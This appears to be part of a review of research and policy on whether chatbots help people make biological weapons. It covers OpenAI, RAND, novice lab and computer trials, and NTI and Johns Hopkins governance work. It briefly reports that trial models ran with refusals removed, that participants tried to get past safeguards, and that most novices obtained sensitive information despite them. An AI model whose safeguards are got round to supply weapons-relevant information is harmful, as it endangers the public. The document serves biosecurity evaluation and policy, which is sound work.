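Walsh also pointed to the high-scoring additional team, and agreed with RAND that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. He described the team's members as adept at reading the academic literature about language models, but according to Mouton and colleagues the literature was about biology. This matters a little, because it means the best plan came mostly from a kind of source that predates chatbots.

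### OpenAI's evaluation with 100 people

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) six days after RAND's final report. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

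The experts who had GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. For that group, this removed one of the main ambiguities in RAND's study. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards.

Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness, while students with it scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI did not find that GPT-4 saved time, although its earlier testers had reported saving hours. It described the gain in accuracy as "at most a mild uplift" and not statistically significant.

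Critics disputed OpenAI's conclusion that the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI had compared several measures, tasks and groups, and anyone who makes enough comparisons will find a few "significant" differences by chance. It therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for example, the threshold for each would be 0.1%. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no correction. Walsh reported that critics had concentrated on this point.

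The correction makes real differences much harder to detect in a study of this size. With 25 people in each arm, a single one-sided test of the kind OpenAI used has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 SD. At a threshold of 0.1%, the difference must be about 1.1 SD for the same power. OpenAI pointed out that standard methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger could do far more harm. That seems right, and it makes the choice of correction a little odd. The most reasonable reading is probably that GPT-4 without refusals gave the experts some help with finding and writing down information, and that the evidence for students was much weaker.

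OpenAI's tasks tested only access to information. The company said that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold people back.

OpenAI ran this test on its own product. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marking schemes, trained the participants and provided the expert graders, so most of the biological expertise came from outside OpenAI. Gryphon was also a company, and none of the four biosecurity nonprofits had a stated role in the test.

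### Novices in a laboratory

For two years, none of these trials required participants to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) filled much of that gap. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. A random half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

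The participants attempted five harmless tasks, which together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Unlike OpenAI, however, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks separately, and this wider gap would not have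 been significant if they had.

The chatbot group also got further through the tasks, even without finishing them, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis combining all five tasks. They estimated that the chance of success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with a chatbot, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but a slight disadvantage remains possible.

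Even with 153 participants, the trial had too little statistical power, because the work was much harder than predicted. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

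The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials when participants had to assemble DNA. People who used chatbots more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of the difficulty is tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

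The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks, which probably made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But a more practised chatbot user or a newer model might have done better, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case.

Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, funded the trial. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. Staff from SecureBio, RAND, Johns Hopkins University and several AI developers helped design or run the trial. A SecureBio scientist also sat on the committee that decided which participants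 had attended enough sessions to be included in the narrower analysis.

### Novices at a computer

A biosecurity nonprofit, SecureBio, had a more central part in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study it carried out with Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The researchers gave novices several of SecureBio's question sets, including its virology test, along with two public ones. Unlike SecureBio's earlier scores, the results show what a beginner could do with a model, though only on computer-based tasks.

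Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several chatbots. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, each usually under only one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

Chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with chatbots and 5.1% without, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with chatbots beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two groups were compared.

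Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. They also wrote in the abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. In the results, that figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim because someone may run into refusals and not mention them.

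The results on the written questions also rest on only ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using chatbots. Even so, the models alone often beat the people using them. The novices apparently discarded some correct answers or failed to ask for them.

The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with chatbots and 58.2% without. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start of that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this removed much of the benefit because the chatbot no longer had to find the paper. The explanation is plausible, though the researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If it is right, much of the uplift came from finding specialist information, which was the subject of the 2023 argument over search engines.

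The two 2026 studies tested many of the same models, so newer technology cannot explain why one found a large gain and the other almost none on its main measure. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. A chatbot can give a novice an answer to write down, but in the laboratory the novice still has to keep cells alive. Zhang and colleagues' figures therefore do not establish an improvement in laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues measured.

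Trials with people are slow, and developers have released stronger models since both trials. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes a cheaper method, in which software marked the answers of 11 models. Early checks suggested that the software marked about as well as human experts. This could help testers keep up with new releases, but like SecureBio's question sets, it cannot measure uplift.

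### How developers rate their own models

AI developers have to choose safeguards before trials like these are finished, and they have increasingly chosen to be cautious. Anthropic ran its own novice trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues also noted that earlier uplift studies had been extremely small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants. OpenAI likewise added safeguards to the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol because it rated the model "High capability" in biology and chemistry.

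These ratings are not proof that the models enable a novice to make a weapon. A developer that worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientific journal would require, as OpenAI argued in 2024. But the same company builds the model, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. Walsh warned that people would suspect a conflict of interest when companies paid for their own studies, but he also recognized that funding nonprofits instead would not give them access to unreleased or modified models. SecureBio now gets some of that access, but only when a developer agrees.

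## How the Nuclear Threat Initiative made its 2023 report

While RAND's teams were writing attack plans in the summer of 2023, NTI was interviewing experts about the same risk. Carter and colleagues wrote NTI's report, and the method they describe does not include testing models. The report came out that October and led to an international forum on AI and biology that is still active.

### From interviews to recommendations

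The Nuclear Threat Initiative set out to answer three questions: what AI tools could do in biology and would soon be able to do, what this meant for biosecurity, and how to govern the tools to prevent misuse without losing their benefits. Using a prepared set of questions, it interviewed more than 30 people who worked on AI, biology, biosecurity or the governance of new technology. In August 2023 it invited interviewees and other experts to a virtual workshop to discuss draft findings and recommendations.

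Most of the report presents the experts' views. Carter and colleagues did not try to get the experts to agree, and they wrote the recommendations themselves, after discussions with NTI's leaders, Ernest Moniz and Joan Rohlfing. They warned that the experts did not necessarily agree with these recommendations.

It is unclear how many experts held each view, because the report uses "nearly all", "many", "some" or "a few" without numbers. In a group of 30, "some" could mean five people or fifteen. The report also lists the key questions for each of its parts, and none of them is about how a chatbot compares with a search engine. If the interviewers used the same questions, the comparison came up only if someone thought of it, and experts who didn't mention it may still have had an opinion.

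An appendix uses public sources to give each language model's developer and size and whether it is open source. It does not cover how well the models answered biology questions.

The report's outside reviewers were James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA; Justin Farlow of the biotechnology company Serotiny; Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific; and staff at Google DeepMind. Diggans and Ritterson had taken part in the project, as had two people from Google DeepMind. Reviewers who took part can catch errors, but they are probably less likely than strangers to question who was consulted. The funding came through Fidelity Charitable, which makes grants on behalf of individual donors, so the acknowledgement does not identify the donor.

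NTI launched the report in London on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit and on the same day as President Biden's executive order on AI. NTI's *Report Launch* lists three speakers who had contributed to the project: Diggans, Antonia Paterson of Google DeepMind and Nicole Wheeler, a co-author. In NTI's press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, another co-author, Jaime Yassif, welcomed the biosecurity measures in the order and on the summit's agenda. The launch came about three months before RAND published its scores.

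### Who the experts were

Carter and colleagues named 27 participants. Grouped by employer, they were:

| Type of employer | People | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | Bath, Bristol, Leipzig, Manchester, MIT, Oxford, University College London, Washington |
| AI developers | 4 | Google DeepMind (2), Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Consulting company and general research institute | 4 | Gryphon Scientific (2), RAND (2) |
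| Biotechnology companies | 3 | Arzeda, ThinkingNode Life Science, Twist Bioscience |
| Research institutes and national laboratories | 3 | European Bioinformatics Institute, J. Craig Venter Institute, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| Biosecurity and science policy groups | 3 | Council on Strategic Risks, Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
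| US government | 2 | National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, Office of Science and Technology Policy |

The list names 27 people, but more than 30 were interviewed for the report, so at least four interviewees are missing. The report also refers to the list when describing the workshop, so some of the 27 may not have been interviewed.

At least seven of the 27 people listed were connected to tests of language models. Kevin Esvelt had conceived the MIT classroom exercise, and six others worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND or Gryphon, though the list does not show whether those six had worked on the tests. The Johns Hopkins center is the only one of the other three biosecurity nonprofits prominent in this work that appears on the list, although Esvelt was also affiliated with SecureBio.

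The panel's members could explain things that no chatbot test would show, such as where laboratory work tends to go wrong, how DNA companies check their orders and which safeguards developers had installed. Some could also report results from their own field. Experts on protein design tools, for example, said that 20 to 50% of designs worked in the most successful kinds of task. But the experts had much less evidence about how far a malicious novice would get with a chatbot. When the workshop met in August, nobody had published a trial that compared a chatbot with the internet alone.

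The panel may also have shared some assumptions. All four people from AI developers worked for companies that kept their most capable language models on their own servers, and none of the 27 panelists worked for Meta, which had just released Llama 2 for anyone to download. A few experts pointed out that if governments required many of the proposed safeguards, this might serve the commercial interests of the larger developers. Every panelist's employer was in the United States, Britain or continental Europe, and a few experts complained that very little was known about how developers elsewhere were handling these risks.

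Some of the experts had also drawn on the same evidence, so a one-hour classroom exercise could influence the report in three ways. Esvelt knew the exercise firsthand, another participant had cited it in an article, and the report itself cited it.

There is a standard formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a group's average estimate. If n experts each estimate something, and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, then:

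equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an invented correlation of 0.2 between their errors, 30 experts would be equivalent to about four independent ones (30 ÷ 6.8). NTI's experts gave opinions rather than numerical estimates, and nobody measured how closely their errors matched, but the example shows why agreement among 30 people who read the same papers and attend the same meetings can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

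### What the experts thought of chatbots

Nearly all the experts thought a malicious person could use a chatbot to learn how to cause harm with a biological agent. The chatbot might also direct that person to further sources, or to companies that do laboratory work for customers. Some raised broader concerns, such as damage to agriculture and false information that could undermine the response to an epidemic.

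Carter and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about how useful a chatbot's information would be. Several believed that language models could quickly give a person who knew nothing about a topic the understanding of an undergraduate, or even a doctoral student. Others argued that a chatbot gathered information faster but added very little to what people had long been able to find online.

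The experts also disagreed about tacit knowledge. Many pointed out that language models could help plan experiments and work out why one had failed, and that future models might give advice based on a video of the work. But many laboratory scientists expected that an attacker would still need significant resources, suitable facilities and several kinds of expertise. Some doubted that a chatbot would help much more than a search engine or a video of somebody doing the procedure. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues preferred YouTube, which gives some support to this view of videos.

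These disagreements concern different parts of the same calculation. In a simplified form:

chance of success = chance of finding the right information × chance of carrying it out

In an invented example, a person with only the internet has a 50% chance of finding the information and, having found it, a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, so the overall chance of success is 1%. If a chatbot raises the chance of finding the information to 90% but doesn't help with the laboratory work, the overall chance rises to 1.8%. If it also doubles the chance of succeeding in the laboratory to 4%, the overall chance rises to 3.6%. An expert could accept that chatbots are far better than search engines and still expect only a small increase in risk, because the laboratory work remains difficult.

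The two novice trials of 2026 gave each side some support, because chatbots helped novices far more with written questions than with laboratory work. Both trials used much newer models than those the experts discussed, so they cannot show who was right about the chatbots of 2023.

Some interviewees had tried the models themselves. The academics among them said that students often used chatbots for coursework, but that the answers were imprecise or inaccurate when the academics asked more technically sophisticated questions. These trials were informal, and the report does not give the questions or the number of attempts. The trials also show more about how useful chatbots are to specialists than to novices, who were the main concern.

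The experts also considered people between those two groups. Someone trained in one area of biology might use a chatbot to move into a neighbouring one, and would already have laboratory skills and a better chance of noticing false answers. That person could find the same information without a chatbot, but perhaps more slowly. In 2026, SecureBio's testers expressed a similar worry about experienced users.

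NTI's publicity was less careful about these disagreements. In the press release, Wheeler said that information about manipulating biological systems was "now easily accessible to a wide population" through language models. That may well have been true, but the press release did not mention that the experts disagreed about how much of this information was already accessible through a search engine.

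### More attackers or worse attacks

Carter and colleagues adapted their main diagram of the risks from an article by one of the participants, Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford University. In the article, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), he distinguished language models from biodesign tools. He argued that language models would make existing knowledge easier to use and so increase the number of people able to cause harm. Biodesign tools would mostly help sophisticated groups, and might let them create something worse than any agent known today. Together, they could let more people carry out more severe attacks.

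NTI's diagram plots the number of people able to cause harm against the amount of harm they could do, with one curve for a world with AI and one for a world without it. The axes have no numbers, and the diagram only illustrates an argument. Sandbrink called his own version "illustrative". NTI was more cautious than he was, writing that language models "may" enable more people to cause harm, where he had written that they "will" lower the barriers.

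Sandbrink supported his argument with historical cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Iraq had all run into trouble when they tried to make biological weapons, and he thought this was partly because the people involved lacked knowledge or practical skill. He also asked GPT-4 about a process that Aum Shinrikyo had apparently misunderstood, and thought the answer might have helped the cult past a critical obstacle. This was another informal trial, which he described in a single sentence. In his abstract he made the stronger claim that GPT-4 could supply information that "could have enabled historical biological weapons efforts to succeed".

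That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his evidence. Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to a relevant written method, but Sandbrink thought he most likely failed at one important task because he lacked tacit knowledge. A better explanation of the method might not have been enough. Sandbrink suggested that an AI laboratory assistant could help with this kind of problem, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether instructions in words would be enough for people with little laboratory experience. He expected that people with only a search engine would have done worse in the MIT classroom exercise, but called for more evidence.

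His argument about perception does not require a chatbot to be useful at all. If chatbots make biological weapons seem easy, more people may try to make them:

expected number of successes = number of people who try × chance that each one succeeds

If ten people try to build a biological weapon and each has a 1% chance, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If twenty try because a chatbot has given them false confidence, it is 0.2, even though nobody has become more capable. Sandbrink pointed out that al-Qaeda seriously pursued such a weapon only after American officials had spoken publicly about the danger. This is awkward for biosecurity groups, because their own warnings about chatbots could have the same effect. None of the trials that compared people with and without a chatbot could measure whether more people would try, because the researchers had asked every participant to attempt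 the task.

Sandbrink's distinction is useful mainly because the two kinds of tool need different policies. In 2023 only a few well-funded companies could build the leading language models, so officials could ask those companies to test their models and restrict access. Biodesign tools came from many university groups, which usually published them in full. For these tools, it made more sense to put checks later, when someone orders the DNA needed to physically make a design.

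Chatbots and biodesign tools were never completely distinct. Carter and colleagues noted that a chatbot could operate a biodesign tool for someone who did not know how to use it. The distinction has become less clear since then. Teran (2026), writing for NTI, reported that AI systems able to write and run their own code had made computational biology available to many more researchers. Such a language model could give more people access to biodesign tools, so it might affect both the number of attackers and the harm they could do.

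### The six recommendations

The first recommendation was to create an international "AI-Bio Forum". AI developers from companies and universities would meet regularly with biosecurity experts from governments and nonprofits to identify new risks, agree on good practice and develop shared resources. The forum would also need a plan for handling dangerous or confidential information. A few of the experts had wanted a more formal body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others thought AI was changing too fast and affected too many fields for such a central body, and NTI's proposal is closer to their view.

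The second recommendation was that governments find faster ways to regulate AI in biology. Officials could shorten the rulemaking process, write policy with AI experts outside government, or give authority to independent bodies. Carter and colleagues expected some of these experiments to fail, so they recommended trying several at once and setting an end date for the new arrangements. Relying on outside experts carries a risk, because those who know the most about the models often work for the companies that sell them.

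The third recommendation was that developers widely adopt existing safeguards. They should test their models, give users a way to report dangerous answers, train models to refuse harmful requests, and control access so that nobody can remove the safeguards. The report recommended that testing begin before a model was widely available, by teams with combined expertise in AI, biosecurity and microbiology. A biosecurity specialist can recognise a dangerous answer that an AI engineer would miss, and a microbiologist can tell whether it would work.

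Nearly all the experts agreed that testing before release was important, but they were unsure how to do it or what would count as a safe model. They did not expect testing to catch every form of misuse, so a few also wanted monitoring after release. The recommendation does not include a comparison with people who have only the internet, or a level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back. These two details later caused the most trouble. A team could have followed the recommendation in full and still produced results like those of the MIT exercises.

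The fourth recommendation was a programme of research on whether certain controls would work, including limits on access to biodesign tools, to the computing power needed to train models, and to certain kinds of data. Many experts were pessimistic about limits on computing power, because people could train many biodesign tools with modest resources and adapt some large language models on a laptop. The report still listed this as an open question. It expressed more doubt about removing public data on pathogen genomes, because this could harm research and disease surveillance. Removing dangerous papers from a language model's training text is a narrower measure, which SecureBio has since helped developers carry out.

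The fifth was to tighten checks on people who order synthetic DNA and other laboratory products and services. Governments should legally require DNA companies to screen their orders, and tool developers should build software that recognises dangerous sequences by their function as well as by their resemblance to known ones. Many of the experts supported stronger screening, which also works against attackers who never used AI. But NTI and some of those it consulted had an interest in the matter. Twist Bioscience sells DNA and already had to compete with companies that did not screen. The authors also recommended support for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which NTI had set up.

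The last recommendation was for governments, development banks and other funders to spend much more on preparing for pandemics, including AI tools to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. This spending would be worthwhile even if fears about chatbots turned out to be exaggerated, since most outbreaks have nothing to do with AI.

None of the six depends much on how the argument over search engines is resolved. That probably made the report easier to use, because officials could start on DNA screening without waiting for RAND's results. It also meant the report gave them little help deciding how urgent the chatbot problem was compared with the others.

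### The forum since 2023

NTI began work on its first recommendation fairly quickly. It held a planning meeting on 11 January 2024 and first convened the forum on 10 and 11 April, in a virtual meeting of more than 25 people. Anthropic and Google DeepMind sent representatives, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States also took part. At a further meeting in June, NTI presented a paper on how the forum should work, and participants suggested pilot projects for safeguarding biodesign tools.

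The body is now called the AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists 19 of the forum's more than 25 members, including people from India, Nigeria, Jordan, Singapore and China, so the forum is considerably more international than the 2023 panel. Three of the 19, Diggans, Ritterson and Sella Nevo of RAND, were also on that panel, and Wheeler was one of the report's authors.

Two working groups started in the autumn of 2024. NTI reported that the group on safeguards for biodesign tools met on 25 September, and the group on future developments, risk assessment and evaluations met on 17 October. More than 50 experts attended the two meetings. In 2025 the forum issued a public statement on AI and biosecurity, supported by more than 35 experts. According to NTI, the statement called on governments to promote safeguards through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

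NTI's recent papers have mostly concerned biodesign tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) takes up one of the open questions from 2023. It proposes that only validated users should have access to tools that add to biosecurity risks, according to *AIxBio*, NTI's announcement of the paper. Sentinel Bio paid for the work and was also one of the funders of the laboratory trial that measured what novices could do. One of its staff is a member of the forum.

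The forum has also published two surveys of new developments, which it calls horizon scans. The second, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), draws partly on interviews, as the 2023 report did. It also raises a problem with managed access. When a developer limits who can use a model to make misuse harder, independent testers may also find it harder to learn what the model can do, unless the developer gives them special access.

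NTI lists no test of a model among the forum's activities from 2024 to 2026. NTI (2025) did announce a tabletop exercise on AI and the life sciences at the Munich Security Conference. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined crisis, which may reveal gaps in a government's plans but does not measure what a chatbot can do.

### A working group on other people's tests

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, set up a working group on how organisations test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. SecureBio provides technical advice. The members come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or carry out such tests. NTI plans to publish voluntary standards for reporting the results.

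The group's founding document, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), says the group "will not conduct or certify evaluations of individual models" or decide whether a developer should release one. NTI has therefore moved from recommending tests to working on how to interpret them, but its account of the forum gives no sign that it has run or funded any.

The document is much more precise about evidence than the 2023 report. It separates tests of what a model can do, tests of whether safeguards prevent harmful help, and studies of how much a model improves people's performance. SecureBio's virology questions tested what models can do, the hackathon's comparison of two Llama 2 versions tested safeguards, and RAND's trial studied people's performance. NTI states that none of these directly measures biological risk. Estimating risk from a test result also requires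 specifying who the attacker is, what that person already has, and which obstacle the model would remove.

The working group also wants testers to report how they set up a model, because the setup can change its score. For instance, some models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering, and testers do not always say which level they used. A low score shows that a model lacks a skill only if the test could detect the skill and the testers tried seriously to bring it out.

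NTI expects the group to produce a list of research priorities, a common vocabulary and a standard form for reporting tests. It also plans an exercise in which members decide separately how a developer should respond to the same finding. If two organisations reach different decisions, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or tolerated different amounts of risk. NTI could not tell these reasons apart from the 2023 interviews because the experts had no common set of results to discuss.

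The rules on information will limit what the group can achieve. Members may discuss only material that is already lawfully public, and they may not share exact questions, unpublished results or ways around safeguards. These restrictions reduce the chance of spreading dangerous information and probably make it easier for Chinese and American organisations to take part. But SecureBio keeps most of its question sets private, and developers publish only parts of their own tests. The group can therefore discuss whether a published method is sound and whether two reports describe comparable tests, but it cannot check the questions in an unpublished test or whether the testers marked the answers correctly.

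## Meetings and papers by Johns Hopkins and smaller groups

Nine days after NTI launched its report, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked a Senate subcommittee for new laws on the same risks. Three weeks later, the Center held a closed meeting with AI companies and government officials. Several smaller groups also met or wrote papers on AI and biology in 2023. As far as their public accounts show, none of these groups tested a chatbot that year. The Center later wrote a lot about how others should test AI models.

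### Inglesby's requests to Congress

The hearing on 8 November 2023 was about AI in health care. The Center's director, Tom Inglesby, a doctor, described benefits such as earlier diagnosis and faster clinical trials in his written testimony, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2023). But his three requests to Congress were all about biosecurity. Inglesby praised the executive order on AI that President Biden had just signed, and wanted Congress to fill the gaps.

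Inglesby first asked for stricter rules on synthetic DNA. The order covered only buyers with federal research funding, and he wanted the health department to have the power to make every American buyer use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. He cited a poll in which 61% of Americans supported this and 12% did not. He also pointed out that about 60% of the market was outside North America, so an American law would leave a large gap without an international agreement.

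The second was for a quick study of whether the order dealt with the gravest biological risks. The order had already commissioned reports on AI and biological weapons, but it did not require agencies to send the reports to Congress or include proposals for new laws. Inglesby had seen earlier government work on biological threats neglect the worst cases, and he feared it would happen again.

The third was for compulsory testing. According to Inglesby, the order required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they did on their most powerful models, but did not require them to do any. He wanted Congress to require testing by anyone, including universities and individuals, who developed a model with serious potential for biological misuse. A government agency would audit the models and tell Congress what further powers it needed to deal with those that failed, such as the power to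 pause their development. He thought testing before release was especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

Inglesby presented no tests by his own Center. He told the senators that nongovernmental research teams had briefed him on early technical studies, which he called "quite worrying". He did not name the teams or describe a result, so the senators could not tell from his testimony whether anyone had compared a chatbot with a search engine. The two MIT papers and RAND's preliminary report were already public, but the briefings may have been about other work. His footnotes cited Anthropic's account of its red-teaming, the launch of NTI's report and a statement published by Helena, an organisation that had held its own meeting on the subject.

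This evidence of danger was thin, but it was probably enough for what Inglesby asked. Two of his three requests were for more information, and the case for DNA screening does not depend on chatbots. He acknowledged that the risks needed more study. His proposal that the government act when a model failed a test was a harder problem, because nobody had yet defined a failure. He expected the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the order had told to write testing guidelines, to help define one.

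### The meeting of 29 November

The Center held its meeting in a Washington hotel from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. It was not for attribution, so the Center would not reveal who had said what. It did publish the guest list, however. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) names 51 participants. Grouped by employer, they were:

| Type of employer | People | Employers |
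|---|---|---|
| US government | 19 | White House offices (10), Departments of Energy (3), Defense (2), State (2), Commerce (1) and Homeland Security (1) |
| AI companies | 9 | Amazon (2), Meta (2), Microsoft (2), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| The host | 7 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
| General research institute and consulting company | 5 | RAND (4), Gryphon Scientific (1) |
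| UK government | 4 | Cabinet Office |
| Universities | 4 | Johns Hopkins, MIT, Stanford, Yale |
| Other firms | 2 | Pathway Policy Group, Watson-Kelly |
| Other biosecurity groups | 1 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |

The British officials, who were responsible for carrying out recommendations from their government's AI task force, joined remotely.

The Johns Hopkins Center invited many of the people who would write any new rules or have to follow them. Nearly half the people at its meeting worked for governments, and the AI companies there included Meta, the best-known publisher of open-weight models. NTI's panel, by contrast, had two government employees among its 27 named participants and nobody from Meta.

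Some participants also knew a lot about testing. Anjali Gopal of MIT was first author on the hackathon paper, and Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI was first author on the report of the company's trial with 100 people. Four people came from RAND, which, like OpenAI, published its comparison with the internet about two months later. Staff from RAND and OpenAI may have discussed early results in private, but the Center's summary doesn't include any.

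The Center asked participants what new legal requirements the United States needed, beyond the executive order, to reduce the gravest biological risks from language models and similar general-purpose systems. It also asked how best to hold the companies that develop and deploy these models accountable. Both questions imply that the order was not enough. Participants could presumably disagree, but no session on the agenda was about whether chatbots had increased the risk.

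After the introductions, the agenda allowed half an hour for choosing the most important risks and another half hour for lessons from regulating other technologies. Three discussions followed, lasting just over three hours in total. An equal split of that time would have given each of the 51 people about three and a half minutes to speak.

The first discussion was about which models should face compulsory testing and what would make the tests effective. The second was about other measures, such as limits on training data, computing power or exports, and about how much risk was tolerable. The third, on penalties, was about what should happen when a test revealed a serious danger and who should pay if a model caused harm even though its developer had followed the rules. The participants said little about biodesign tools, except that these also deserved attention soon.

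### Four takeaways

The Center published its summary on 19 December. In its press release, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) said the discussion was about sharing perspectives, not reaching a consensus. The four takeaways are the Center's own views, and it warned against attributing them to the group or any participant.

The first takeaway was that agencies should prioritize threats that could cause a pandemic. The Center accepted that weapons which do not spread from person to person could also cause mass casualties, but thought governments should begin with threats that might be impossible to stop. This makes sense if testers have little time, but tests designed around pandemics might miss smaller attacks, which would probably be much easier for a novice with a chatbot.

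The second was that the government should block the release of a new or updated highly capable model until testers had checked it for serious pandemic risks and the developer had dealt with any they found. The Center wanted independent testers with biological expertise to take part, the government to carry out spot checks, and companies to be required to report incidents without being blamed for them. It also wanted testers to consider what might happen after release, since users can retrain a model or connect it to other software.

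This went further than Inglesby's testimony three weeks earlier, when he had asked for compulsory tests and a report on what powers the government would need. But the Center had not said what result would count as failing a test. The agenda had included the question of whether developers should keep the risk "as low as is reasonably achievable" or meet some other standard. In the summary, the Center wrote only that they should mitigate risks "adequately". Like NTI, it did not ask for a comparison with people using a search engine.

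The third takeaway was that AI developers, officials and biosecurity experts needed a way to exchange information quickly, because developers know their models and biosecurity experts know the threats. The Center proposed a permanent forum where they could share sensitive material, including red-teaming results. Members of NTI's 2026 working group, by contrast, may discuss only what is already lawfully public. The Center's forum would be more useful to testers but harder to run across borders, and companies would have to trust it with their secrets.

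The last takeaway was that Congress should set a legal standard of care and make developers that fell below it liable for the harm they caused. Developers that followed good practice would get some protection, called a safe harbour. The Center also wanted Congress to consider strict liability for catastrophes, under which a company pays even if it was careful. The new law might override conflicting state laws, which would make things simpler for companies.

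Gopal and colleagues had also proposed liability, but only for developers of open-weight models, and with compulsory insurance. The Center's idea covered a wider group and depended more on good tests, because a safe harbour protects the public only if the practices it requires reduce the risk. In 2023 nobody knew which tests reduced it.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The Center called the risk "nascent" and wrote in a footnote that it was still unclear how much AI models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons. It also pointed to growing evidence that models could help scientists design and carry out experiments, though that evidence was about trained people rather than novices.

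It argued that the government should require safety measures anyway, before researchers had settled these questions. That can be reasonable when the possible loss is very large. In an invented example, a testing rule costs developers $100 million a year and would halve the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion:

yearly benefit of the rule = 1/2 × yearly risk × $10 trillion

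The benefit equals the cost when the risk is 1 in 50,000 a year. A minister who thinks the risk is probably higher than that should support the rule, even if nobody can prove it.

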